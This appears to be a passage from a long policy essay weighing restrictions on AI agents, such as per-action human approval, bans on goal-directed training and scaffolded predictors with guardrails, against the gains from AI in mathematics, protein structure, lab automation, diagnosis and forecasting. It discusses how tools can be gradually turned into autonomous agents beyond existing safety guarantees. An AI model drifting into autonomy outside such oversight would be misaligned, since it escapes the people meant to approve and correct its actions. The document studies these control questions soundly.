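If LawZero succeeds, anyone with access to the predictor could use it to build an agent. Suppose a company's web server has failed, and a scaffold is programmed to get it working within an hour. The scaffold queries the predictor, which gives restarting the server a 40% chance of success, installing a patch 60%, and restoring yesterday's backup 85%. The scaffold selects the backup, but the guardrail estimates a 30% chance that this would erase customers' orders and blocks it. The scaffold then installs the patch, gives the predictor the result and queries it about the next step. The predictor has no preference about the server, because the goal is a line of code in the scaffold, which the company can read and change.

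This method could require a lot of computation. If the scaffold evaluates 20 actions at each step and queries the predictor about both the success and the risk of each, a task of 50 steps takes 2,000 predictions. A model with agentic training might propose one action at each step, which takes only 50 predictions. Planning ahead is harder still, since 20 possible actions at each of ten steps give about ten trillion sequences, and the scaffold would need help choosing which to consider. It could query the predictor for what an experienced engineer would try next, but it would then tend to miss plans that no engineer would think of.

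Under a ban on training models towards goals, developers could still build agents by putting the goals in the scaffold rather than the model. If scaffolds worked well, the ban's only drawbacks would be the extra computation and the loss of any skills that a model can learn only through agentic training. This might satisfy people who worry mainly about hidden goals, but those who object to autonomous action itself would need a second rule for scaffolds.

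The second rule would have to govern what happens to the predictor's answers, for example by requiring a person to approve each action. It could not work by restricting questions, because an engineer who wanted to repair the server personally would ask the same three questions as the scaffold, and blocking them would make the predictor much less useful as an adviser. Requiring approval for each action would bring back the handovers, even in tasks of many short steps.

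People may also have strong reasons to connect a predictor to a scaffold. *Tools want to become agents*, an online essay, argues that when someone asks a very capable tool for the best way to reach a goal, the answer will often be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal, because the tool is the most powerful resource available. One commenter objects that a tool stops once it has given its answer, and the reply is that the answer can still recommend an agent. This could happen even if the tool has no hidden motives. If the company asked the predictor how to keep its server running all year, the accurate answer might be to let a scaffold do it.

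Another commenter asks how to stop people from gradually turning a tool into an agent when each small addition seems like a good idea at the time. The company might first let the scaffold restart the server without approval, then install patches, and later buy more computing capacity. The model would stay the same, and each addition might save hours of work. But the 2026 theorem would not cover the resulting agent, and LawZero is still researching how to make such agents safe.

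## Scientific discovery with and without agents

Both sides of the debate over agents cite science, where AI systems now do different parts of the work with very different amounts of autonomy. Some make a single prediction and stop, some find and write whole mathematical proofs, and some choose experiments that robots then run. The loss from restricting agents depends on which of these tasks produce the discoveries and whether a system that only answers questions could do them equally well.

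### Protein structures

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does and which drugs can bind to it. AlphaFold predicts the position of each atom from the sequence of amino acids, and scores how reliable each part of the prediction is. It compares the sequence with those of related proteins in other species, because two amino acids that tend to change together during evolution probably touch in the folded protein.

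*How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) examines what happened after July 2021, when researchers gained access to hundreds of thousands of AlphaFold's predicted protein structures almost overnight. Experimenters had already found the structures of only 8% of the 570,000 well-documented proteins in the study's sample. According to the paper, finding a single structure by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. At $100,000 each, the remaining 524,000 would have cost about $52 billion.

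The proteins with known structures served as a control group, because a prediction added little to what researchers already knew about them. Hill and Stein found that published basic research on the proteins without a known structure increased by 15% to 40% relative to the control group, with larger effects towards the end of the period. New papers on these proteins were also much more likely to cite AlphaFold, which suggests that the predictions caused the change.

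A relative increase does not show that biology as a whole sped up. Suppose researchers used to publish 100 papers a year on proteins without known structures and 100 on other proteins. If those numbers rise to 132 and 110, the relative increase is 20% and the total grows by 21%. If they change to 110 and 92, the relative increase is still about 20%, but the total grows by only 1%. Hill and Stein describe their finding as a shift in research towards less-studied proteins. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, reach a similar conclusion from 245,396 experimental structures. Researchers had been studying fewer and fewer novel proteins for years, and this decline stopped after AlphaFold's release.

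The predictions did not replace laboratory work either. Hill and Stein found that researchers kept solving structures by experiment at almost the same rate as before, and that many used a prediction as a starting point for interpreting their measurements. Google DeepMind (2025), summarizing an Innovation Growth Lab (2025) study of 5 million publications, patents and protein structures, reports that researchers who used AlphaFold submitted over 40% more novel experimental structures. Both findings can be true, partly because structural biologists who were already the most productive were more likely to adopt AlphaFold.

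The evidence of benefits in drug development is weaker so far. Hill and Stein found no increase over the first three years in experiments that test whether potential drugs bind to the newly predicted proteins, though their data are noisy and drug companies often keep such experiments private. DeepMind points out that clinical articles are twice as likely to cite research linked to AlphaFold as to cite typical work in structural biology. But Innovation Growth Lab's *AI and science are colliding* describes the effect on patents, clinical articles and disease research as moderate and mixed.

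AlphaFold is therefore good evidence that a system can make a major scientific contribution without acting. Its effect on medicine so far has been limited because much work remains after the prediction, including, Hill and Stein think, more basic research on the proteins. AlphaFold also depended on experimenters who, since the 1970s, had chosen proteins to study, purified them and measured their structures, producing about 130,000 public examples. In a field without such records, someone has to decide what to measure, and measure it, before a predictor has much to learn from.

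### The mathematical results of 2026

AI has advanced much faster in mathematics, which needs no laboratory. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-mentioned problems, 32 were resolved in six months, more than from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four. The best-known result is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof in November 2026 while working with internal versions of Claude, the company's AI model.

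Among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the results that people had obtained over the previous decade. These figures do not support some people's suspicion that AI was mainly good at finding counterexamples, where a system can try many candidates until one works.

On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI released separate proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about how many additions and multiplications a calculation requires. For a square table with *a* and *b* in the first row and *c* and *d* in the second, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For a table with 20 rows and 20 columns, writing out either one takes about 2.4 quintillion products. A known shortcut computes the determinant in a few thousand steps. The proofs show that, over ordinary numbers, the number of steps needed to compute the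 permanent must grow faster than any fixed power of the table's size, so the permanent has no comparable shortcut.

*Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an internal Claude model discovered Anthropic's proof, wrote the 70-page paper and produced about 73,000 lines of computer-checkable proof, while researchers helped with the presentation. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026), in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, adds that the two companies' proofs share some ideas but differ at key steps. It also cites the Cambridge researcher Tom Gur, who thinks the advance goes far beyond earlier mathematical techniques.

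The invariant subspace problem followed on 2 December. When a globe turns, every point on its axis stays on the axis, so the axis is an "invariant" line. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every well-behaved operation on a Hilbert space, a kind of infinite-dimensional space, must also keep some smaller part of the space within itself. An internal Claude model showed that the answer is no by constructing a counterexample. Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the proof, and improved its presentation. In *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), Go Check Yourself describes rebuilding the formal version separately and running it through three proof checkers, all of which accepted it.

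### One answer or a team of agents

A proof credited to a model may or may not have needed an agent. The model could have found it in one long chain of reasoning, or many copies of the model could have worked together using software tools. AI systems have done impressive mathematics both ways.

The clearest case of a system that only answered questions is from 2025. According to Scientific American, an experimental OpenAI system solved five of the six problems in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, which was enough for a gold medal. It worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without the internet or other tools. The problems were difficult, but the people who set them already knew the solutions.

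By August 2026, OpenAI had reported ten results from its unreleased model Astra in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Each result settles a long-standing open problem or makes substantial progress on one. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes the company's estimate that finding all ten solutions took roughly $2,000 of computation, or $200 each. People then worked with Astra to turn the arguments into papers.

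In October, OpenAI released results on 372 more problems, out of 4,000 it had given its model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that 63% of the 372 were full solutions and another 27% solved special cases. The average result used about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computation, which they very roughly value at $100 to $1,000. They conclude that OpenAI cannot have used the teams of 10,000 agents that had worked on some earlier problems. Most of these results therefore did not require a huge team, although three hours of computation could still include software tools or several attempts in parallel. But one of the most important results, a partial version of the Riemann hypothesis, did not come from the standard procedure, according to OpenAI.

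Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* gives a much more detailed record of a search that did use a team. It describes an earlier attempt on the Riemann hypothesis, which says that all the important zeros of the zeta function (points where the function equals zero) lie on one line. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of them do, and in August 2026 Claude raised the proven minimum to 67.2%.

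An employee who was not a mathematician asked Claude to attempt the full hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas, which all failed. The employee, who contributed little except encouragement, asked it to try again, and it spent a day and a half directing about 60 subagents, other copies of the model with their own tasks. They wrote hundreds of programs, ran 2,400 commands and checked their ideas against zeros that mathematicians had already calculated. Some reviewed other subagents' proofs or looked for counterexamples. Claude also downloaded 54 papers to check that nobody had already published the result.

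Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* follows one subagent through three hours and 34 minutes of this work, during which it used its tools 53 times. Another copy of Claude had told it which idea to develop. The subagent found that the idea did not work, then used the same mathematical object in a way its instructions had not suggested. A person might have made the same change after reading a report on the failure, but the work would have had to wait while that person read such reports from 60 subagents.

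### What a restriction would cost mathematics

As with Robin, the burden of requiring approval would depend mainly on what counts as an action. If a person took 30 seconds to approve each of Claude's 2,400 commands, the approvals would take 20 hours and achieve little, because most of the commands only did calculations and few people could tell from one command whether the search was going well. If only actions outside the computer needed approval, the team could have worked almost exactly as it did, with a person supplying the 54 papers.

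Limiting open-ended autonomy would reduce the benefits even less, because the problem, the tools and the computing budget all had natural bounds, and the subagents did not need money or contact with strangers. Agents that prove theorems as a team inside a closed computer are still agents, but they need very few permissions.

A ban on training models towards goals could sacrifice much more scientific progress, because current models get much of their reasoning ability from reinforcement learning. The successes of 2026 are therefore weak evidence of what a predictor trained without rewards could do. If the ban exempted reasoning training, mathematics might lose almost nothing.

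Autonomy also does not guarantee success. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom had AI systems work without human help on 68 open problems, which Bloom had chosen from 652 for their interest and difficulty. Each system had a budget of $300 per problem, and GPT-6 Astra solved two of them. In November 2026, a public project put 117 agents to work on P versus NP, the question of whether every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve. *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* (Maier, 2026) reports that the agents had proved 457 minor results after about 20 hours, but Maier sees no sign that these bring an answer any closer.

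### Proofs that check themselves

Mathematics suits a system that only answers questions, because people can check a proof without trusting its source. Lean, the most widely used software for this purpose, is a language for writing proofs. Its kernel, a small program, checks that each step follows from the axioms or from earlier steps by fixed rules. The kernel rejects an invalid proof whether a person, an agent or a predictor wrote it, and whether or not the author had a hidden goal.

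Failed attempts also cost little. OpenAI's October release contained full solutions to about 234 of 4,000 problems, or about one for every 17 attempts. If each attempt cost between $100 and $1,000, each full solution cost between $1,700 and $17,000, counting the failures. Suppose instead that an AI gives a biologist 17 possible explanations, only one of them right, and each takes a $100,000 experiment to test. Finding the right one could cost up to $1.7 million, even if the AI's suggestions were free.

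People still have to check that the statement written in Lean matches the original question, because the checker confirms only that the proof establishes that statement. Mathematicians already knew of operations on Banach spaces, a broader family than Hilbert spaces, that have no invariant subspace, so a Lean proof about a Banach space would have passed the checker and added nothing new. Go Check Yourself traced every definition in Anthropic's statement to confirm that it concerned a Hilbert space. Checking a statement is far quicker than checking a proof. For the zeta function result in OpenAI's October release, the statement is nine lines long and the paper is 199 pages.

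Many AI-written proofs still lack a formal version. Leech and colleagues report that 42% of OpenAI's October results came with a complete Lean proof, and that within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Mathematicians have to read the proofs that lack a complete Lean version, which takes far longer than the model took to write them.

People may also have to read the proofs to get much practical benefit from them. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes that he knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results. He expects uses to follow once people understand the new ideas, unless they leave the understanding to AI as well. If the benefit depends on human understanding, a system that explains a proof well could be worth more than one that proves more theorems. Agents would matter more if AI also took over the work of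 turning new mathematics into technology.

### Experiments in a closed loop

Laboratory science lacks a quick, inexpensive way to check results. In *Claude accelerates protein design*, Anthropic observes that most recent AI discoveries have come from areas where people can verify results relatively quickly. AI is starting to speed up experimental work too, but often in the parts done on a computer. In one test, Claude received a two-sentence prompt and the raw files from a contract laboratory. It finished two analyses in 23 and 19 minutes and put the purity of a sample at 96.4%, compared with the laboratory's figure of 96.33%. This saved a good deal of skilled work, but the laboratory had already made and measured the sample.

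An AI system can do more in a closed loop, where it proposes a test, a robot runs it and the result shapes the next proposal. This does not require a model with goals of its own. In 2020, chemists at the University of Liverpool reported on a mobile robot that searched for a better catalyst for making hydrogen from water with light. They chose ten variables, such as the amounts of different ingredients, and the robot ran 688 experiments in eight days. The best mixtures were six times as active as the ones it started with.

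Bayesian optimization, a statistical method, chose the robot's experiments. It predicts how well each untested mixture will perform and how uncertain that prediction is, then favours mixtures with high predicted performance or high uncertainty. Suppose the predicted score is 50, give or take 2, for mixture A and 45, give or take 15, for mixture B. A program that ranked mixtures by predicted score plus the margin of error would give A 52 and B 60, so it would test B first. If B then scored only 40, the program would lower its predictions for similar mixtures and might test A next.

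The predictions could come from a system like Scientist AI, and the rule for ranking mixtures is a line of code that the chemists can read. But the whole arrangement pursues a goal over hundreds of steps without approval for each one, so it is an agent, though a very narrow one. It would be allowed under a ban on training models towards goals or a limit on open-ended autonomy, but not under a rule requiring approval for each experiment.

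Newer robot laboratories follow the same basic pattern on a larger scale or with broader questions. One ran more than 30,000 experiments in six months, and in another, Eve studied yeast. Systems built on language models can also search the literature, interpret an unexpected result and suggest a variable that nobody had included. A more general agent could add most in these tasks, because a fixed formula for choosing mixtures can't do any of them.

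Suppose that a scientist can approve a new experiment instantly, but only between nine and five on weekdays. The robot runs one experiment at a time, and each depends on the result of the last:

| Length of each experiment | Experiments per week without approval | Experiments per week with approval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 56 | 15 |
| 24 hours | 7 | 5 |
| 14 days | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When experiments take three hours, the closed loop runs almost four times as many as a setup that needs a scientist's approval, even though the approvals themselves take no noticeable time. The delay comes entirely from nights and weekends. A laboratory could avoid some of it by running several experiments at once or hiring a night shift. The closed loop saves no time when experiments take two weeks.

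The scientist could also approve the method of choosing instead of each choice. In the Liverpool experiment, people fixed the ingredients and the ranking rule in advance, so they had already accepted every mixture the robot might make. A law that counted this as approval would preserve nearly all of the gain for a narrow search. It would help less with an agent that could propose a new ingredient overnight, because nobody could have assessed that ingredient beforehand.

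A laboratory could measure what autonomy adds by giving the same model and equipment to two teams. One team would let the model choose every experiment, and the other would treat its choices as advice. The teams should be compared after equal numbers of experiments as well as after equal time. If the autonomous system were ahead after 100 experiments each, it would be making better choices than the people who overruled it. If it were ahead only after a month, it might just have run more experiments by working overnight. An advantage from better choices would be harder to recover if autonomous agents were restricted, unless the scientists learned to follow good advice.

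Many scientists now use AI more as an adviser than as an agent. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed over half a million scientific messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's use. Scientists looking for a research direction often asked for suggestions, but those with a specific question usually supplied the idea themselves and asked ChatGPT to refine or evaluate it. On average, scientists followed up about a third of their requests by asking for clarification, checking or revision. These habits partly reflect the product, since people mostly use a chatbot for conversation, and scientists who want an agent may use other software.

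### More hypotheses than tests

When AI makes the early stages of research easier, ideas can pile up faster than laboratories can test them. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. The scientists also said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, most of which they spent on more research. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that bottlenecks are moving to later stages, such as testing ideas and verifying what AI produces.

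The survey relies on scientists' own estimates and cannot show how much of the change in their backlogs AI caused. But the conclusion fits the evidence on AlphaFold, where better predictions led to more basic research without a visible increase in early drug testing. It also fits the difference between fields. According to Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, researchers use AI a great deal, but it helps them less in the laboratory. Codreanu himself told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that tasks AI may not yet do well still constrain discovery.

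The backlog can be read as an argument for agents and robots. If ideas are now plentiful and testing is scarce, another system that suggests hypotheses adds little, while one that tests them addresses the shortage. Limiting AI to advice would then prevent it from helping with the scarce part of research. Automated testing would also become more valuable as prediction improved, because more good ideas would be waiting to be tested.

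But a larger backlog does not necessarily mean that a laboratory is discovering less, because AI can also help it choose what to test. Suppose AI gives a laboratory 100 new hypotheses a month, of which five are correct, and the laboratory can test ten. A predictor that ranks the hypotheses puts two of the correct ones in its top ten and four in its top 40. Robots would let the laboratory test 40:

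| Method | Tests per month | Correct hypotheses found | Hypotheses added to the backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 10 | 0.5 | 90 |
| Ranking by a predictor | 10 | 2 | 90 |
| Robots, random choice | 40 | 2 | 60 |
| Robots and ranking | 40 | 4 | 60 |

The predictor quadruples the number of discoveries without reducing the backlog. Robots alone also quadruple it, and the two together work best. A scientist surveyed in the second laboratory would say that the backlog was growing as fast as ever, even though the laboratory was making four times as many discoveries.

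None of the four methods requires an agent, because a robot can run 40 experiments from a list a scientist has approved in advance. An agent would help only if early results gave reason to change the rest of the list before the scientist was back at work.

The backlog could instead show that physical capacity limits both kinds of AI. An agent with access only to a computer would have to wait for microscopes, animals and technicians, just like a scientist with a list of predictions. Even an agent with a robot needs materials and a machine that can perform the particular test, and many tasks in a biological laboratory still require people. Buying one more machine may matter far more to a laboratory than whether a person or an AI system chooses what to put in it.

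## Medicine and forecasting

Medicine and forecasting are well suited to AI that does not act, because most of what people want from them is good advice. A patient with an unexplained illness wants to know what is wrong, and a farmer wants to know when the rains will come. The benefit still depends on what people do with the advice, since a doctor has to order the test and the farmer has to plant.

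### Diagnosis step by step

Most medical AI receives all of a patient's symptoms, test results and scans at once and returns a diagnosis. A doctor starts with much less and has to decide what to find out next. Microsoft built a system called MAI-DxO to work as a doctor does, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026).

Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, tested the diagnostic system on simulations of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each simulation starts with two or three sentences about the patient. At each turn, the system can ask a question, order tests or commit to a final diagnosis. A separate AI model holds the full case file and reveals only what the system has requested. If the system orders a test that the real doctors never ran, this model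 invents a plausible result, because answering "not available" would hint that the test was off track.

MAI-DxO uses one language model to play five doctors. The first keeps a list of the three most likely diseases and updates their probabilities after each finding. The second picks up to three tests that best distinguish between those diseases, much as Bengio's Scientist AI would pick experiments. The third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, the fourth objects to expensive tests that would reveal little, and the fifth checks the panel's work for consistency.

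In the version *Science* published in October 2026, MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of the hard cases. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* reports that physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On a second set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

The comparison put the physicians at a disadvantage because they were generalists working alone, and in practice many would have sent such puzzling patients to a specialist. Every hard case also ended in a diagnosis, so the study could not measure how often the system would order needless tests for people with nothing seriously wrong. It involved no patients, so it did not measure whether anyone would have recovered sooner.

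Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston tested an OpenAI model on real records of cases that the hospital's emergency department had already treated, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026). They graded its diagnoses at three moments between the patient's arrival and admission. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that the model was correct or nearly correct 67% of the time, against 55% for physicians. That lead is much smaller than the one in Microsoft's simulation, but the two studies differ in too many ways to say why. In the Boston study, the model only read the records and gave diagnoses, and nobody acted on them.

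Current models may also be weaker at the start of a case than at the end. HealthDay's *Large Language Models Perform Poorly for Differential Diagnosis* (2026) reports that Arya Rao and colleagues at Harvard found language models accurate at naming the final diagnosis but worse at listing the possible ones. This matters for a system that chooses tests, because it is unlikely to test for a disease it hasn't listed.

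### Whether MAI-DxO is an agent

In the simulation, MAI-DxO was an agent because it pursued a goal over many steps and received the result of every test it ordered without needing anyone's approval. On the benchmark's web page, *SDBench*, Nori and colleagues call the system being evaluated a "diagnostic agent".

A hospital could use the same software as an adviser by having a doctor approve each order. Karnofsky's argument that a tool and an agent differ only in the last step fits this case well. Approval would also cause little delay. If a case takes six rounds of questions and tests, and a doctor spends two minutes on each, approval takes 12 minutes, which adds less than half a percent to the total time if the tests take two days. The delay would be significant only if the doctor were unavailable for hours.

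A ban on training models to pursue goals would be a bigger obstacle. In the 2025 experiments, the best-known version of the panel ran on OpenAI's o3, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning. A predictor could fill the same five roles if it were as capable as o3, but nobody has yet shown that one is.

In the 2025 results, o3 with a simple prompt solved 78.6% of the cases and ordered an estimated $7,850 of tests and visits per patient. With the panel, it solved 79.9% and ordered $2,397 worth. Almost all of the accuracy came from the underlying model, and the panel mainly saved money by choosing tests better. A doctor could get both the accuracy and the savings by following the system's recommendations.

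It is harder to decide whether doctors *should* always follow the system's diagnoses. Suppose they review its diagnoses in 100 hard cases, of which 83 are right. If they correct 30% of its mistakes but reject 10% of its right answers, they gain about five correct diagnoses and lose about eight, so accuracy falls to 80%. To break even, they could reject no more than about 6% of the right answers. The "human filter" that Zhu and colleagues saw in their bargaining game could therefore harm patients.

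The benchmark counts the cost of an unnecessary biopsy only in dollars, but a real biopsy can also cause bleeding or infection. A doctor may therefore be right to decline a risky test even if it would slightly improve the chance of a correct diagnosis. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess in which patients will interact with MAI-DxO while physicians assess them independently. The study will test the system on real people, but comparing the two sets of assessments will not show which leads to better health.

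### Breast screening in Sweden

The strongest evidence for AI advice in real care comes from MASAI, a randomised trial of 105,934 women aged 40 to 74 in Sweden's breast-screening programme. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard. In the other group, an AI system first scored each mammogram's cancer risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The system also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists to examine.

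The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next screening. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, or roughly 82 and 93 women in groups of about 53,000. A difference of 11 could easily be chance, so AusDoc's headline overstates the result. The trial showed that AI support was not meaningfully worse than two readers, which is what it was designed to test.

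The other gains were clearer. AI support reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44% and helped them find 29% more cancers without raising the false-positive rate, according to The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*. Finding more cancers does not always help patients, because some would never have caused harm. But AusDoc reports 21% fewer large tumours and 27% fewer of the more aggressive types among the interval cancers, which suggests at least some of the extra detections were beneficial.

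The AI system in MASAI did slightly more than advise. Its score determined how many radiologists looked at each scan, and nobody approved each decision. Most of the labour saving came from this automatic sorting. This is very little autonomy, since the hospital had set the rule beforehand, but a law requiring a person to approve every decision a system made could prohibit it.

In MASAI, a radiologist still read every scan, so the trial could not measure how many cancers the AI would miss if it cleared low-risk scans alone. Readings per woman fell from two to about 1.1, so letting the AI do this could save at most the remaining 56% of the original reading work.

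### An adviser in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs primary-care clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers see patients on their own, much as nurse practitioners do. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses an OpenAI model to check the notes and plans that an officer types during a visit. When it gives a warning, the officer decides whether to change the plan. Michigan Public (2026) describes an officer named Njeri who heard a whoosh in an infant's heartbeat. She credits the tool with prompting her to refer the child to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect that she says she would otherwise have missed.

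An early study of an AI tool for clinical decision support covered nearly 40,000 visits to 15 clinics, according to Devex's *Africa's AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully*. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) reports that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. It estimates that the tool would prevent diagnostic errors in 22,000 visits a year at Penda alone. The benefit depended on fitting the tool into the clinicians' routine and actively encouraging them to use it, according to the same paper.

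A randomised trial then tested whether patients did better when clinicians used AI Consult. It assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without the tool and covered more than 9,600 patients. ReachMD's *AI Clinical Support Tool Improved Primary Care Decisions* (2026) reports that treatment failed in 2.2% of visits with the tool and 2.0% without it, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. It also reports that officers with the tool kept better records, planned treatment better and spent less on antibiotics. Deaths, hospital admissions and patient satisfaction were similar in both groups.

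The two studies can both be right. Most people who visit a primary-care clinic recover whatever the officer does, so fewer errors may not lead to many more recoveries. The Penda trial, with fewer than 5,000 patients in each group, was also too small to detect a modest benefit. If the tool reduced treatment failure by 15%, from 2.0% to 1.7%, a trial would need about 32,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and even more because patients of the same officer tend to have similar results.

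The result still weakens the claim that advice alone will deliver large health gains. Better decisions help only if the patient can get the medicine, attend the follow-up visit and see the specialist. But an agent that placed orders for the officer would face the same shortages. It might do more by following up on missed appointments or finding a specialist with a free slot, tasks that AI Consult leaves to the clinic.

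### How much faster a new drug could arrive

For a disease with no treatment, the main delay is in developing one. In 2010 Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly published a widely used estimate that a successful drug takes 13.5 years to develop. Discovery, from choosing a biological target to refining a promising molecule, took 4.5 years. Preclinical safety work took one year, the three phases of human trials took 6.5 years, and submission and regulatory review took 1.5 years.

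If AI halved only the discovery stage, it would save two years and three months, or 17% of the total. Even instant discovery would leave nine years for the remaining stages. Amdahl's law applies here too, with trials as the slow step that limits the overall speedup.

Agents could shorten some of the later stages, because a trial involves a great deal of office work. Staff write the protocol, agree contracts with hospitals, search records for eligible patients, clean the data and prepare the application to the regulator. Suppose this work accounts for a third of the trial period and a third of the final stage, and that agents halve it:

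| Stage | Usual time (years) | AI halves discovery | Agents also halve the office work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 4.5 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Preclinical work | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Human trials | 6.5 | 6.5 | 5.4 |
| Submission and review | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| Total | 13.5 | 11.25 | 9.9 |

The agents save another 16 months. Most of that time could still be saved under a rule requiring human approval, since people would check whole documents and not every keystroke. If eight major documents each waited a week for approval, one after another, the checks would take about two of the 16 months. Delegating more work to agents would not shorten the time it takes to learn whether patients are still well a year after treatment.

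Better predictions might shorten clinical trials more than agents could, by helping researchers choose better drugs to test. Amodei argues that trials are slow partly because many of the drugs in them barely work, and weaker drugs do need larger trials. Suppose 40% of patients recover without treatment. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drug that raises this to 45%, a trial needs about 1,530 patients in each group. For a drug that raises it to 60%, it needs only about 95. If hospitals can enrol 50 patients a month in total, enrolment takes about five years for the weak drug and four months for the strong one. Regulators may still want a larger trial to look for rare side effects.

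Prediction can also reduce failures. In Paul and colleagues' figures, 54% of drugs pass the first phase of trials, 34% the second and 70% the third, and regulators approve 91% of the applications that follow, so a drug entering trials has a 12% chance of reaching patients. If a predictor could pick candidates well enough to raise the second-phase pass rate to 50%, the overall chance would rise to 17%. The same number of drugs entering trials would then yield almost 50% more approved drugs, without an agent or any change in the timetable.

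This calculation estimates the value of good predictions, but it is not evidence that anyone can make them. AlphaFold's effect on drug development has been hard to detect so far. When a plausible mechanism does not help patients, companies usually discover this in the second phase of trials. Predicting that result would require data on how human bodies respond to drugs, and much of that data comes from earlier trials.

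### Predicting world events

Doctors can often check a diagnosis later, and forecasters can always check a prediction once the date has passed. ForecastBench, a public test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, tests AI models and people on questions about future events, so the answers cannot be in any model's training data.

It uses the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

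In October 2025 the institute gave its superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, a difficulty-adjusted score of 0.081, where lower is better. The best AI model at the time, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. Models had been improving by about 0.016 a year, and the institute projected that they would match the superforecasters around November 2026, plausibly between December 2025 and January 2028. The leading models are now several generations newer than GPT-4.5, so the 2025 gap is a poor guide to whether superforecasters are still ahead.

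AI also closed in on strong human forecasters in tournaments. In the summer of 2025, a system from the British start-up Mantic finished eighth in a competition on the forecasting site Metaculus, ahead of most human entrants. The system divided each question into smaller tasks and gave them to several language models.

Forecasting often requires many searches for recent news, but it does not require a system to change anything in the world. An approval rule that exempted reading would therefore hinder it little, as with Robin's literature search. If training models towards goals were banned, forecasts would have to come from a predictor such as Scientist AI.

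These two tests measure only accuracy. Nobody had to use the forecasts to make a decision, so the tests do not show how useful the forecasts were.

### Predicting the weather

Weather forecasting is a clearer success for AI that only predicts. Conventional models divide the atmosphere into millions of boxes and use the laws of physics to calculate how air, heat and moisture move between them, which takes a supercomputer. An AI weather model learns from decades of past weather to predict conditions a few hours ahead. It then uses each prediction as the input for the next to forecast the following days.

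Google DeepMind's GraphCast, published in 2023, beat the leading conventional model, run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, on 90% of 1,380 measures. One such measure is temperature at a given height several days ahead. GraphCast produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute on a single chip. Its successor, GenCast, gives a range of possible outcomes with probabilities, and in 2024 it beat the centre's equivalent system on 97% of 1,320 measures. The centre has run its own AI model alongside its conventional one since February 2025.

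These systems make no choices and pursue no goals, yet they outperform the physics-based models that scientists spent decades improving. They still depend on that earlier work. GraphCast was trained on records that a conventional model had helped to reconstruct, and its forecasts start from an estimate of the current weather that conventional software assembles from satellite, balloon and ground station data. Like AlphaFold, GraphCast relied on data that people had already collected.

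### When a forecast is worth something

A forecast has value only if it leads someone to act differently. For example, a fruit grower might pay $1,000 a night to protect an orchard from a frost that would otherwise destroy $10,000 of fruit. Protection is worthwhile when the chance of frost exceeds 10%, because 10% of $10,000 is $1,000. If frost comes on 5% of nights, a grower with no forecast never pays for protection and loses $50,000 over 100 nights.

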